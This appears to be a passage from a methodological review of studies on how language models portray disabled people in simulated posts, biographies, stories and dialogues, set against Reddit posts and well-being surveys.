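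Disabled personas use "not" much more often (10.6). Many of these negations probably belong to stock phrases that reassure the reader or correct a prejudice, such as "you're not alone" and "my disability doesn't define me". "Alone" (7.6), "doesn't" (5.6) and "define" (4.5) are on the same list, along with the hashtags #YouAreNotAlone and #DifferentNotLess. The frequent use of "not" therefore need not mean that disabled personas complain more.

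"But" (6.7), "sometimes" (7.6), "often" (5.5) and "despite" (4.5) are also more common in the disabled personas' posts. These words suit someone who admits a difficulty and then qualifies it. In the Gemini post printed in the paper, an autistic persona describes overwhelming noise and the effort of social contact, then adds, "But I'm also incredibly proud of who I am."

The generic persona seems to write as a newcomer making conversation, while the disabled persona seems to teach readers about disability. The generic persona's distinctive words include "new", "introduction", "newbie" and the hashtag #HelloWorld, and "what's", "comments", "recommendations" and "chat" suggest that it asks readers about themselves. The disabled persona's distinctive words include "awareness", "understand", "misconceptions", "questions" and "affects", as in a sentence about how cerebral palsy affects movement.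 Every prompt asked for an introduction on social media, but only some asked about disability, so the teaching role appears to come partly from the models.

Posts written as a disabled person were also longer in all three models, averaging 243 tokens against 180 for Gemini, 222 against 184 for GPT-4o-mini and 248 against 181 for Mixtral. Bombieri and colleagues give pooled averages of 238 and 178, but the second should be 181, since each model contributed the same number of posts.

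### The challenge–growth–acceptance storyline

Bombieri and colleagues also describe a difference in plot. The disabled personas' posts tend to move from a challenge, through growth, to acceptance. In the Mixtral post by a persona with depression, the writer struggles to get out of bed, learns the importance of self-care and comes to appreciate the resilience of the human spirit. Generic posts often recount a single day in which the writer doesn't change.

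This observation matters because a post can present disability as a lesson without using heroic vocabulary. It is also the least tested finding in the experiment. The paper gives examples but no count of how many posts follow the pattern, and Bombieri and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation, particularly by disabled people, among their limitations.

The examples may exaggerate the contrast. All three generic samples describe what the writer did "today", so they probably answer the prompt about the day's activities. The samples written as a disabled person discuss life with a condition and may answer the prompt about experiences related to disability. A person without a disability might well tell a story of challenge and growth too if asked about an experience such as emigration or divorce.

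Coders could check this by reading posts about the same activity and marking which stages each one contains. If a blind persona's account of the day's activities ends in self-acceptance while the generic persona's ends with an everyday detail such as pasta, the storyline comes from the label. The word list gives some reason to expect this, since "learned", "challenges", "acceptance" and "overcome" are more typical of the disabled personas.

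### Where the comparison is uneven

The prompt about disability and the one about "status" produced a sixth of the posts on each side. Both words became distinctive, with z-scores of 11.5 for "disability" and 5.7 for "status". "Disability" would surely have been distinctive without the prompt, because it also names one of the personas, but "status" would not have been. The words "related" and "relevant", which appear near "status" on the generic list, may come from the same prompt.

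The mismatch could affect topics as well as single words. "Your status" is an odd phrase to use about a person, so a model has to interpret it. If the model takes it to mean employment or family, the generic posts will contain more about jobs and children, while the corresponding disabled posts will be about disability because the prompt asks for that. Of the main themes, work is the most exposed to this problem.

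Another sixth of the disabled posts came from the persona with depression. Suppose sadness accounts for 20% of the emotion-linked words in that persona's posts, but 8% in the generic posts and in those of the other five disabled personas. The average for all the disabled posts would then be 10%, and the two-point gap would appear to be about disability in general even though one persona produced it. "Heavy", "bed", "weight", "fog" and "darkness" are on the disabled personas' list, and depression is the most likely source for most of them.

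Label words also complicate the emotion results. All the models show more sadness, less joy and less anticipation, and the label word "blindness" would produce the same three changes in the earlier example. The rise in trust for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain this way. Extra sad words would lower the trust share, so something else in the posts must have raised it, unless a label word itself has a trust tag.

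Word choice gives some support to the disabled persona's lower joy share. "Excited" (z-score 7.2), "amazing" (5.3), "absolutely" (5.2) and "breathtaking" (4.7) are all distinctive of the generic persona, which seems to be the more exuberant of the two. No comparable set of sad words supports the higher sadness share, and "sadness" itself has a z-score of only 2.1.

### How much could be chance

Bombieri and colleagues report no correction for multiple tests. This matters little for the emotion shares, because they found 20 significant differences in 24 tests, and testing at the usual 5% level would produce only one or two false positives on average. It matters more for the word lists, which involve thousands of tests and include many words with scores just above 1.96.

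Repeated prompts are a bigger concern for the emotion shares. The t-tests count every post as an independent observation. If the earlier rough estimate of 142 independent observations on the disabled side and 32 on the generic side is right, the margins of error are about 2.6 times wider than the tests assume. To be significant, a difference would have to reach 0.38 standard deviations, which corresponds to an original p-value below one in a million. The paper reports only that the p-values are below 0.05, so readers cannot tell which of the 20 differences would still be significant.

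### What holds up and what needs a recount

Three findings hold despite these objections. The first is that nearly all the posts are positive, whether written as a disabled person or as a generic person. No plausible correction would turn hundreds of positive posts negative.

The second is the difference in length. If the mismatched activity alone caused it, the posts written as a disabled person for that activity would have to average about 520 tokens, nearly three times the length of a generic post. By the same calculation, the persona with depression can't be the only cause either.

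Third, the posts written as a disabled person shift in subject towards inclusion and accessibility, and away from hiking and recipes. The z-scores are high, and no prompt mentioned any of these topics. The exact size of the shift is uncertain, and so is how it varies across the six personas. Accessibility may well be a theme in the blind persona's posts and hardly appear in those of the persona with depression.

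The claims about sadness, joy and anticipation need a recount, as do those about work, parenthood and the vocabulary of strength. Much of this is possible with the posts that Bombieri and colleagues released:

1. Keep only the five activities that both sides share, which leaves 300 disabled and 300 generic posts per model.
2. Set aside the persona with depression and report it separately, which leaves 250 disabled posts.
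3. Mask the label words and score the emotions again.
4. Calculate the difference between the two sides for each activity and model. This gives 15 differences for each emotion, and readers can see whether they all point the same way.
5. Count the percentage of posts that mention paid work, children or a hobby, and leave out posts with unfilled blanks.

The recount would cover only five activities. Even if all five showed a difference in the same direction for one model, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.06, because five fair coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time. The recount could establish what these models did with these prompts, but a claim about simulated disabled people in general would need many more tasks.

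### Evidence from newer models

All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and Bombieri and colleagues warn that their results may change as developers update the models. No one appears to have published a replication of the posts experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. A full set of 720 posts would require only about 150,000 tokens per model. The larger recent tests use other kinds of text, such as the roughly 25,000 stories covered in Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026).

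The closest test on newer models is a survey experiment by two members of the same team, *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (Bombieri and Rospocher, 2025). They told models to pose as a US resident and answer multiple-choice questions about age, education, work, income, disability and life satisfaction. Some versions of the prompt added a sentence such as "You are a person with a disability". They used GPT-4o-mini again, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, and ran each version 200 times in separate conversations.

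When the prompt named no group, the four models always made the resident white, born in the country and employed by a private company, and never gave the resident a disability. Average life satisfaction ranged from 7.4 to 8.1, compared with 6.0 in the real survey. The result supports treating "a person" as a non-disabled default, at least for American residents.

In every model, adding a disability changed the answers more often than adding a gender or an ethnicity did. Bombieri and colleagues summarise the new profiles as having less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. This fits the posts, in which the disabled personas show less joy and seem to talk less about work. It does not confirm the findings from the posts, because selecting an income bracket is a different task from choosing what to write about. Lower incomes may also be accurate, since disabled people often have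 a lower socio-economic status.

The survey experiment also shows that a model's answers may vary little when a prompt is repeated. Across the 200 runs with no group named, GPT-4o-mini produced 10 different completed questionnaires, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 22, OLMo 2 produced 75 and Gemma 3 produced 7. GPT-4o-mini's resident was married and between 25 and 34 years old every time. Posts have far more room to vary than multiple-choice answers, but the 60 posts that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each generic prompt may still describe much the same young professional.

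## Biographies, stories and dialogues that mention a disability

In the social media posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected, the simulated person always speaks in the first person. People rarely call themselves remarkable or ask whether they should be out without supervision, but a biographer or a character in a story can say such things about them. Other kinds of text can therefore reveal associations that the posts would miss. Some of the tests that use these texts also cover newer models.

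### Biographies with a disability added

Wu and Ebling (2024), in *Investigating Ableism in LLMs through Multi-turn Conversation*, started with 100 one-sentence biographies from Wikipedia, chosen to cover a range of countries and occupations. They had ChatGPT change the names in case the models already knew about the people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini then expanded each biography to five sentences. In the next message, the researchers said they had forgotten an important detail, such as that the person was deaf, and asked the model to add it to the text. They did the same for blindness, physical disability, intellectual disability and mental illness, so each model produced 500 pairs of biographies.

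Wu and Ebling used the log-odds method to find the words that set the revised biographies apart from the first drafts. "Despite", "resilience" and "challenges" appeared on all ten lists, one for each of the five conditions in each of the two models. "Overcoming" appeared on nine lists and "determination" on eight. Both lists for blindness also included "tactile", along with "heightened" or "senses", which may reflect the compensating gift that Barnes described in fictional blind characters.

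The word "inspiring" appeared on only three of the ten lists, but when Wu and Ebling read the biographies, they often found disabled people portrayed as sources of inspiration. A biography can evidently do this without using the word. The biographies are also more heroic than the social media posts, where "resilience" was barely distinctive of the disabled personas.

For several of the conditions, adding a disability slightly raised the biographies' VADER sentiment scores, which were all very positive to begin with. Part of this increase may come from how VADER handles "despite" and longer texts, since "despite" was on every list of distinctive words and adding a fact is likely to make a text longer.

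A more serious limitation is that the second prompt asks the model to work the disability into the biography. A model told about an "important detail" will naturally give it some space. The experiment can show how a model presents a disability when it has to mention it, but not how prominent the disability would otherwise be. A useful control would ask for the same revision with a different forgotten detail, such as a childhood on a farm. Words like "unique" and "remarkable" might appear in those biographies too, though "despite" probably wouldn't.

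The fixed careers also lead to unlikely pairings of career and disability. One of the 100 people, renamed Nikita Patel, is a sociologist, philosopher, literary critic and poet. When the researchers add that Patel has an intellectual disability, the combination is so unusual that "despite" is hard to avoid. The word is harder to justify in the biography of a deaf poet, because deafness doesn't make writing poetry surprising.

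### Everyday stories about intellectual disability

For *Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities*, Coffey, Krahn and colleagues (2026), from Special Olympics and Oregon State University, had five models write roughly 25,000 short stories. The stories were about ordinary activities rather than distinguished careers, and according to Disability Scoop, these included crossing a street, playing a sport, shopping and working. Half the stories were about a person with an intellectual disability and half about someone with no stated diagnosis. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the five models, then coded the stories for signs of bias.

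Special Olympics' press release *Is AI Fair?* (2026) lists patterns that appeared in all five models. Characters with an intellectual disability were supervised more and relied more on others to make decisions. They were often younger than the other characters, even when the prompt gave no age. Many stories presented them as inspiring for doing everyday tasks, but stories about them also showed more hesitation about including them and sometimes had a negative tone. The stereotype of people with Down syndrome has the same mix of praise and exclusion.

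According to the press release, stories about people with intellectual disabilities were, in some cases, over 100 times more likely to have a paternalistic tone. This ratio doesn't show how common the tone was, because it could come from one paternalistic story in the comparison half and 100 in the other, or from 100 and 10,000. A very low rate in the comparison stories is to be expected, since there is little reason to be paternalistic towards an unremarkable adult running an errand.

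The age difference is probably the easiest of these results to trust, since coding a character's age requires less interpretation than coding paternalism. There is also no obvious reason for a shopper with an intellectual disability to be younger than other shoppers. Supervision is harder to interpret because many people with intellectual disabilities do receive support, though Special Olympics points out that many also live independently and make their own decisions. Unless the researchers masked the diagnosis, GPT-4-Turbo could have coded the same help as paternalism in one story and as kindness in another.

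### What else a model assumes about a disabled character

The details that a model adds to a story can also be revealing. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words, written by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as "low income" or "some disability", and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model chose everything else, and three other language models then recorded the character's traits across 19 categories. Each model answered each prompt once, so about 8,300 of the stories came from prompts that gave the main character a disability.

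The researchers measured each association by its lift:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{trait}\mid\text{disability})}{P(\text{trait})}$$

Lift is how often characters with a disability have a trait, divided by how often all characters in the comparison have it. In their main analysis, Le Jeune and colleagues kept only associations with a lift of at least 2. This rule is stricter for disability than it looks because the published lists contain only two values, "some disability" and "no disability". If the two groups are the same size, the overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, so the lift can't exceed 2 even if only characters with a disability have the trait.

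This may be why disability seldom appears as a starting point in the main results. Human raters judged 118 of the 784 associations there harmful, and only one of these starts from disability. It links disability to poor health and appears in two of the 23 models. A longer list on the StereoTales website separates the results by language and includes smaller lifts. If the groups with and without a disability are the same size, a lift of *L* means that the trait is *L*/(2 − *L*) times as common with a disability as without one. The last column below uses this formula.

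| Trait of the disabled character | Languages, out of 10 | Lift | Times as common as without a disability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic education only | 10 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Woman | 9 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Unemployed | 8 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Immigrant | 8 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Divorced or separated | 5 | 1.8 | 9 |

These ratios are rough because the groups won't be exactly equal, since some stories don't reveal the trait in question, and because a list of associations that passed a significance test tends to overstate the gaps. The gaps are still large, and they are consistent with the survey experiment, in which adding a disability gave the simulated American resident less education and a lower income. The 23 models include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the pattern is not limited to models from 2023 and 2024.

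The associations also hold in the other direction. In all 23 models, characters in poor health were more likely to have a disability, and in 21 models, retired characters were too. Both associations are plausible. When the results are broken down by language, low-income, homeless and rural characters were also more likely to have a disability in all ten languages.

A panel of 247 people in Britain rated whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.2 for disability and unemployment, 4.1 for disability and being a woman, and 4.0 for disability and basic education. The associations and ratings don't measure tone, and a cheerful story about an unemployed disabled woman could get a high sentiment score.

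### Autistic students in a simulated group project

In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini spoke both as an autistic person and about one. It played four college students who shared a dormitory and had one afternoon to finish a group assignment. The researchers made a different student autistic in each of four versions, told the other students, and ran each version 30 times. After every conversation, they asked both participants how it had gone.

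When the question did not mention autism, the non-autistic students reported difficulties after 58.24% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43.23% of those with another non-autistic student. The significance test treats all 1,336 answers as independent, although answers from the same simulation are not. The gap would still be significant if the effective sample size were only a sixth of that number.

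Other questions asked about autism directly:

| Question | Non-autistic student, about an autistic partner | Autistic student, about a non-autistic partner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did you treat your partner differently because they are autistic, or because they are not? | 76.96% yes | 38.57% yes |
| Did you have difficulties because your partner is autistic, or because they are not? | 34.87% yes | 75.52% yes |

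The non-autistic students seem to do most of the adapting, while the autistic students have most of the trouble. In their explanations, non-autistic students offered patience, clear instructions and regular checks on their partner's progress. Autistic students were grateful for this and rated their treatment 9.21 out of 10 on average. Some who took off part of a point explained that the others could have acknowledged their autism more. In one answer, a messy table with papers and coffee cups was taken as a sign that an autistic student might feel overwhelmed.

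Park and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini presents autistic people as socially dependent. They contrast this with the double empathy problem, an autistic researcher's argument that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. The explanations mostly describe the autistic student's trouble with hints, social cues or noise, although the figure of 75.52% could be read as blaming the non-autistic partners.

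The direct questions are leading, however. A model that has to say whether autism caused a problem may be more likely to report one. The non-autistic students blamed autism for difficulties in 35% of the mixed conversations, but with the neutral question, difficulties were only 15 percentage points more common in those conversations than in the others. The setup also gives only one student a neurological label. Testing another label that might affect group work, such as "shy", would show how much of the extra consideration is specific to autism.

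### Chatting with a persona with Down syndrome

The Persona-L study tested a similar kind of imitation with people who know those with Down syndrome well. Wu and colleagues interviewed ten family caregivers and professionals, including speech therapists and teachers. Each participant created three personas with Down syndrome, one each for family, education and employment, and then chatted with one of them.

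Participants found much of the content accurate. The personas liked Taylor Swift and used checklists and visual schedules, as many people with Down syndrome do. The way the personas spoke was less convincing. One caregiver complained that "everything is just so pleasant and nobody would say this", and another participant thought the replies sounded like a job interview. The replies kept giving an answer, a reason and a question in return.

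The study had no generic persona for comparison, so the cause of the cheerfulness is unclear. The Down syndrome label may have caused it, but Persona-L also emphasises abilities by design, and chatbots tend to be pleasant anyway. The social media experiment makes the last explanation quite plausible, since almost all of its generic posts were positive too.

Persona-L's component for flagging stereotyped sentences had an F1 score of 99% for Down syndrome stereotypes, but the test set contained only 34 of them. GPT-4 generated most of the Down syndrome examples by expanding 30 hand-written sentences into 500 more, so the test sentences were probably very similar to the training ones. The component also checks one sentence at a time, so it can miss relentless cheerfulness, which only becomes apparent over several replies.

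No one with Down syndrome took part in the interviews, and the caregivers had strong expectations. One thought that only a "very high functioning" person could be a waiter or work in customer service. Special Olympics, by contrast, criticises stories that underestimate what people with intellectual disabilities can do. One reader could therefore find a persona with an ordinary job unrealistic, while another could see it as a welcome correction.

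### Two hiring managers discuss a candidate

The most negative passages come from dialogues in which other people discuss a disabled person. For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write conversations between two hiring managers about an applicant for a job as a school teacher or software developer. The models were Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Of the 47 applicant profiles, one gave no identity and the other 46 described the applicant as blind, autistic or having cerebral palsy, often together with a gender, a nationality or an Indian caste. Each model wrote five conversations for every combination of profile and job, for a total of 2,820 across the six models.

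GPT-5 then checked each conversation for eight kinds of harm:

- "One-size-fits-all ableism" assumes that everyone with a disability has the same traits or needs.
- "Infantilization" questions the candidate's competence or independence because of the disability.
- "Technoableism" treats technology as a way to fix or overcome the disability.
- "Anticipated ableism" raises or gives in to other people's possible prejudice.
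- "Ability saviorism" offers help without evidence that the candidate wants it.
- "Inspiration porn" admires the candidate for their identity instead of their qualifications.
- "Superhumanization" credits them with extraordinary skill or resilience because of that identity.
- "Tokenism" values them mainly for improving diversity.

The LLM judge found at least one of these harms in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates and 43.3% of those about the candidate with no stated identity. The second figure shows how easily a conversation can qualify. If the judge wrongly flagged each category 5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would flag about a third of conversations that contained none of the harms.

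Phutane and colleagues also report that some harms were up to 58 times as common when a disability was stated. Only 60 conversations had no stated identity, so one flagged conversation among them gives a rate of 1.7%, and 58 times that is 97%. The largest ratios therefore probably depend on one or two flagged conversations in that group. The difference is certainly real, but these ratios are a poor measure of its size.

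The categories are also broad. GPT-4.1's line "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else" counts as technoableism. The line does treat the productivity of people without disabilities as the standard, but a manager who asks about screen readers may just be planning to buy one. DeepSeek's remark that "some parents or students might be unsure about a blind teacher" and Llama's question about how a blind woman would manage a classroom are harder to defend.

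Such remarks are more likely because the prompt lists the disability among the candidate's key details and makes the candidate the topic of conversation. Even so, the managers could have discussed only experience and teaching methods, but they almost always mentioned disability.

The rates of the five disability-specific harms were all close to 100%, so they differed little between disabled candidates. The other three categories varied more. Conversations about autistic candidates contained the most superhumanisation, with claims of intense focus and, in one from Gemini, the hope of "bug-free code". Teaching candidates received more inspirational praise than developer candidates, often as examples to their pupils. The average rate of these three harms rose by 10% to 51% when the disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste, compared with 6% for men and members of a dominant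 caste.

These labels are fairly reliable, though some more than others. Three of the researchers at first agreed only weakly on what counted as a harm, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion and two more rounds of practice, they reached 0.71. GPT-5's labels were then compared with human labels for 100 conversations, and its F1 scores ranged from 0.75 for anticipated ableism to 0.97 for tokenism.

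### Assessing and answering a disabled person

When a model replies to a disabled user or assesses their work, it writes in its own voice and its words have direct consequences. Amplitude, a magazine for amputees, reported in 2024 that ChatGPT had ranked résumés lower when they listed achievements related to disability. Park and colleagues describe research in which ChatGPT compared résumés that were identical except for a mention of disability. It often overpraised the candidate whose résumé mentioned disability while subtly playing down their experience. Tan and colleagues found a similar combination in feedback on essays by students labelled as disabled.

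A kinder tone in these tasks can thus accompany a worse outcome for the disabled person. These tasks also call for a different comparison than simulation does. A blind user who asks how to prepare for a job interview may want an answer that mentions screen readers, so the advice can differ from what other users get, but it should be as accurate and useful. In a simulation, the problem is a blind person who mentions screen readers where they are irrelevant, such as in every post about breakfast.

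### Why the tone rises in some tests and falls in others

When Wu and Ebling added a disability, the biographies became slightly more positive, while the social media posts became a little sadder and less joyful. Amplitude reported a study in which ChatGPT and Gemini described disabled people as having fewer favourable qualities and more limitations than other people. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies asked for different kinds of text and measured them differently.

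Genre accounts for much of the difference. Biographies celebrate achievements, so a model that associates disability with difficulty may present it as an obstacle the person has already overcome, using words such as "despite" and "resilience". In a hiring discussion, the obstacle still lies ahead, so the same association can produce doubt, such as a worried question about classroom management. The model may also give one speaker objections just so that the other has something to answer.

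Point of view also matters, because a first-person speaker can admit to frustration but would sound vain praising their own courage at length, whereas a narrator can praise it freely. In the autism simulations, the same model's output described quite different experiences of the same conversations depending on which student was speaking.

Mentioning a disability can make the tone more positive or more negative, depending on the condition. Autism led to praise for exceptional focus in the hiring dialogues but to reports of struggle in the group project. When the biographies mentioned mental illness, "struggles" became one of the distinctive words in both models' output, and GPT-3.5's also included "battling". Characters with an intellectual disability were younger and more dependent in the everyday stories. The hiring managers treated technology as a fix more often for blind candidates than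 for those with autism or cerebral palsy. An average over several conditions may therefore show little change in tone even if the tone changed considerably for most of them.

Finally, measuring tools differ in what they count as negative. Phutane and colleagues ran four common toxicity and content-safety tools on their hiring dialogues, and none flagged any of the conversations, including those that GPT-5 had marked for several harms. The managers in the dialogues are polite and often mean well. A sentence such as "Despite being blind, she is a remarkable teacher" contains no insult for a toxicity filter to find, and a sentiment lexicon would probably score it as positive, but a coder looking for inspiration narratives would flag it.

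To test whether tone depends on the disability or the genre, researchers could have a model write a post as a blind teacher, a biography of that teacher and a staff-room conversation about them, then the same three texts for a sighted teacher. Every text would be rated with the same sentiment score and by the same human coders.

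## How simulated posts compare with what disabled people write

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* also compares the 1,080 posts that the models wrote as disabled personas with about 1,250 posts by disabled people, which Bombieri and colleagues collected from six Reddit forums. They scored both sets with the same tools. VADER classified 53.06% of the Reddit posts as negative and nearly all the simulated posts as positive.

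Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models idealise disability and leave out its hardships. The difference in tone is far too large to be a measurement error. Whether it amounts to idealisation depends on how well the Reddit posts represent what disabled people would write given the same prompt.

### Choosing the Reddit posts

The six forums match the six disabled personas: r/disability, r/blind, r/autism, r/depression, r/deaf and r/cerebralpalsy. Relatives, doctors and researchers post there too, so Bombieri and colleagues had Mixtral keep only posts in which the writer wrote about themselves in the first person and explicitly mentioned their own disability or illness.

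The researchers then randomly selected 450 of the remaining posts from r/disability and 220 from each of the other forums. Three people reviewed this sample and removed about a fifth of it. They kept 93% of the posts from r/depression but only 75% of those from r/blind.

The reviewers saw only the posts that Mixtral had kept, so they could not restore any it had wrongly discarded. The filter also favours certain subjects. A deaf person's post about a television series would be excluded unless it mentioned deafness. The filter is a sensible way to find disabled authors, but the resulting collection cannot show how often disabled people write about disability. Bombieri and colleagues add in their preliminary paper that some authors may be bots or people pretending to be disabled.

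### Pain, jobs and money

The depression classifier labelled 20.42% of the Reddit posts as showing severe depression and 26.26% as showing moderate depression. It detected almost no depression in the simulated posts. The Reddit posts also had higher shares of anger, disgust, fear and sadness, while the simulated posts had higher shares of joy, trust, surprise and anticipation.

The table groups some of the distinctive words by subject, with their z-scores.

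| Subject | More typical of Reddit posts | More typical of simulated posts |
|---|---|---|
| Health | pain 9.1, doctor 6.9, surgery 4.8 | selfcare 4.6 |
| Work and money | job 10.2, work 7.4, money 6.0, afford 3.7 | project 3.1, freelance 2.0 |
| Family | parents 7.2, mom 5.5, child 4.7 | – |
| Inclusion and access | – | community 17.1, accessibility 13.2, inclusion 10.7 |
| Feelings | hate 6.3, tired 5.8, scared 5.5 | grateful 9.3, joy 8.8, proud 8.2 |
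| Addressing readers | anyone 6.6, wondering 4.8, advice 4.5 | everyone 17.7, introduce 13.4, hello 10.1 |

Among the emotion-linked words, 68.82% of the tags on the Reddit posts' distinctive words were negative, compared with 18.91% for the simulated posts.

Simulated posts by disabled personas use "work" less often than those by the generic persona, and less often than disabled people's posts on Reddit. The Reddit posts often mention jobs, which suggests that the models don't use the word less because disabled people have less to say about work. The subject matter also differs, with the simulated posts mentioning colleagues and freelance projects while the Reddit posts discuss pay, quitting and unemployment.

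The simulated posts also use vocabulary closer to the social model of disability, such as "barriers" (6.6) and "accessibility", while the Reddit posts often mention doctors and diagnoses. This doesn't mean that the Reddit authors hold the medical model, since a person can blame society for most of the disadvantages of being disabled and still need advice about surgery.

The simulated and real posts even use different words for the conditions. "Blindness", "deafness" and "disability" are typical of the simulated posts, while "disabled" and "depressed" are typical of the real ones. The models are probably repeating nouns from prompts such as "a person with blindness".

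### How much r/depression explains

One of the six forums is about depression, which might account for the gloom in the forum posts. It supplied 204 posts, about 16% of the total. Including it is fair because one of the six disabled personas also has depression, so the simulated posts have nearly the same proportion. But including it also means that the overall percentages describe blind or deaf writers poorly.

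The published totals limit how much r/depression can explain. Even if VADER classified all 204 of its posts as negative, about 44% of the posts from the other five forums would also be negative. If all 204 received a depression label, so would about 36% of the other posts. r/depression could explain more of the severe depression labels. It could supply up to four-fifths of them, which would leave a rate of only 5% in the other forums. The preliminary paper reports that posts with signs of depression appeared in every forum, but it doesn't give separate rates.

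### Asking for help and introducing oneself

A larger problem is that the real and simulated authors were writing for different purposes. Every prompt asked the model to introduce itself on social media. Few people join r/blind just to introduce themselves, and many write because something has gone wrong or they have a question their friends can't answer.

Bombieri and colleagues note that the forums describe themselves as places to share experiences and make friends, not as places to vent. People may vent there anyway, since "vent" (2.8) is among the distinctive words of the Reddit posts, along with "advice", "wondering" and "anyone", as in "has anyone else had this?" The simulated posts contain words typical of introductions, including "name" (14.2) and "Alex" (14.2), evidently a name the models often give themselves.

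The posts also cover different time spans. "Today" (14.7) and "morning" (7.7) are typical of the simulated posts, and four of the six activities in the prompts concerned the writer's day. "Years" (11.3), "months" (8.3) and "diagnosed" (6.6) are typical of the Reddit posts. A person explaining a problem to strangers has to give some of its history, which is rarely positive.

VADER probably exaggerates the contrast, since even a calm question about which specialist treats nerve pain contains a negative word.

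The purpose of the post probably doesn't fully explain why the simulated posts were so positive. One prompt told the models to ask the community a question or for a suggestion, and each model wrote 60 posts for it as disabled personas. GPT-4o-mini wrote only one post in 360 that wasn't positive, so at least 59 of these 60 were positive, as were at least 47 of Gemini's. Asking for a question was evidently not enough to make the posts sound troubled, but the prompt also asked for an introduction and gave the models no problem to write about.

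A fairer comparison would have models and disabled people write for the same occasion. A researcher could take the problem from each Reddit post, such as a lost job or a new diagnosis, and ask a model to write to the same forum about it. Alternatively, disabled volunteers could answer the original prompts. If the volunteers wrote cheerful introductions, much of the contrast would disappear.

The sample posts suggest one difference that might hold more generally. A post from r/autism and one that Gemini wrote as an autistic persona both describe being overwhelmed. Gemini's post then lists the talents that autism brings and invites readers to build a more inclusive world. The Reddit author wants to be left alone, and the excerpt contains no lesson. Bombieri and colleagues see the same contrast in many other posts, but they did not count how many real posts end in acceptance.

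### Surveys of well-being

Bombieri and colleagues also infer from the Reddit posts that disabled people have very negative experiences, which inaccessible surroundings sometimes make worse. Forum posts are weak evidence for this because contented people have less reason to write them. Official surveys are better evidence because they also reach those people.

Britain's Office for National Statistics reported in *Disability, well-being and loneliness, UK* (2019) that disabled people rated their anxiety at 4.27 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.66 for non-disabled people. Disabled people also gave lower ratings for happiness and life satisfaction, and 13.3% said they felt lonely often or always, compared with 3.4% of non-disabled people. People whose main health problem was a mental impairment had the worst ratings.

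The gap in well-being is real, but disabled people are not uniformly miserable. More than 86% of the disabled respondents did not report frequent loneliness. In *The disability paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. They called this a paradox because outsiders tend to assume that such lives are undesirable.

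There are several objections to the paradox. The interviews had no non-disabled comparison group, and nearly half of the respondents did not report a good quality of life. Ratings are also hard to compare between people, since someone who has recently been very ill may call an ordinary week excellent. Finally, the finding is a paradox only to those who expect disability to make people unhappy, an expectation many disabled people would dispute.

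Studies that follow the same people over time avoid some of these difficulties. Richard Lucas, in *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being* (2007), used large German and British panel surveys that questioned people before and after they became disabled. Their well-being fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little in the following years, which is strong evidence against the idea that people simply get used to disability. The finding doesn't apply to people born blind or deaf, who have no time before their disability to compare.

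The surveys don't show what proportion of posts should be cheerful. They measure how people feel about life in general, but people often post about particular events, and those with satisfying lives still write miserable posts when their benefits stop. The surveys do suggest that a realistic set of disabled personas would include both contented and unhappy people, with a higher proportion of unhappy people than in a non-disabled set.

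### The missing group of writers

To test whether models distort disability in particular, researchers need texts by disabled and non-disabled people, and simulations of both. Bombieri and colleagues have three of these four groups. The percentages below are the shares of positive posts, and the figure for the generic persona is approximate.

| | Disabled | Not disabled, or unspecified |
|---|---:|---:|
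| Human | 47% | not collected |
| Simulated | 98% | about 99% |

Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparison group of people without disabilities. They explain that such posts are hard to collect because people rarely mention not being disabled and have no forums devoted to it. They leave this comparison to future research and don't think its absence undermines their findings. It doesn't affect the finding that the simulated posts differ from the Reddit posts, but it does undermine the claim that models idealise disability, because the generic persona is just as cheerful and nobody knows how cheerful comparable non-disabled people would be.

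Let *D* stand for disabled and *N* for non-disabled writers, with *s* for simulated and *h* for human texts. The difference between simulated and real disabled writers then splits into two parts:

$$D_s - D_h = (N_s - N_h) + [(D_s - N_s) - (D_h - N_h)]$$

The part in round brackets is how much more positive models are than people when disability is not involved. The part in square brackets is the simulated gap between disabled and non-disabled writers minus the human gap, which is the part specific to disability. The left side is 98 − 47, or 51 percentage points. How it divides depends entirely on the missing number:

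| Positive posts by non-disabled people (assumed) | General cheerfulness of the models | Part specific to disability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 69 points | −18 points |
| 47% | 52 points | −1 point |
| 70% | 29 points | 22 points |

In the first row, disabled people write more positive posts than others do, and the simulated posts don't reflect this. In the middle row, the simulated posts are simply too positive for both groups. In the last row, disabled people write fewer positive posts than others do, and the simulated posts show little of that difference. The well-being surveys suggest the last row is more likely for the population as a whole. But the right comparison is with people who seek help online, and those who write about debt or divorce may write posts as negative as any on r/disability.

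The same uncertainty applies to the finding that disabled personas have a higher sadness share than generic ones. Depending on the corresponding gap in human writing, that increase could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

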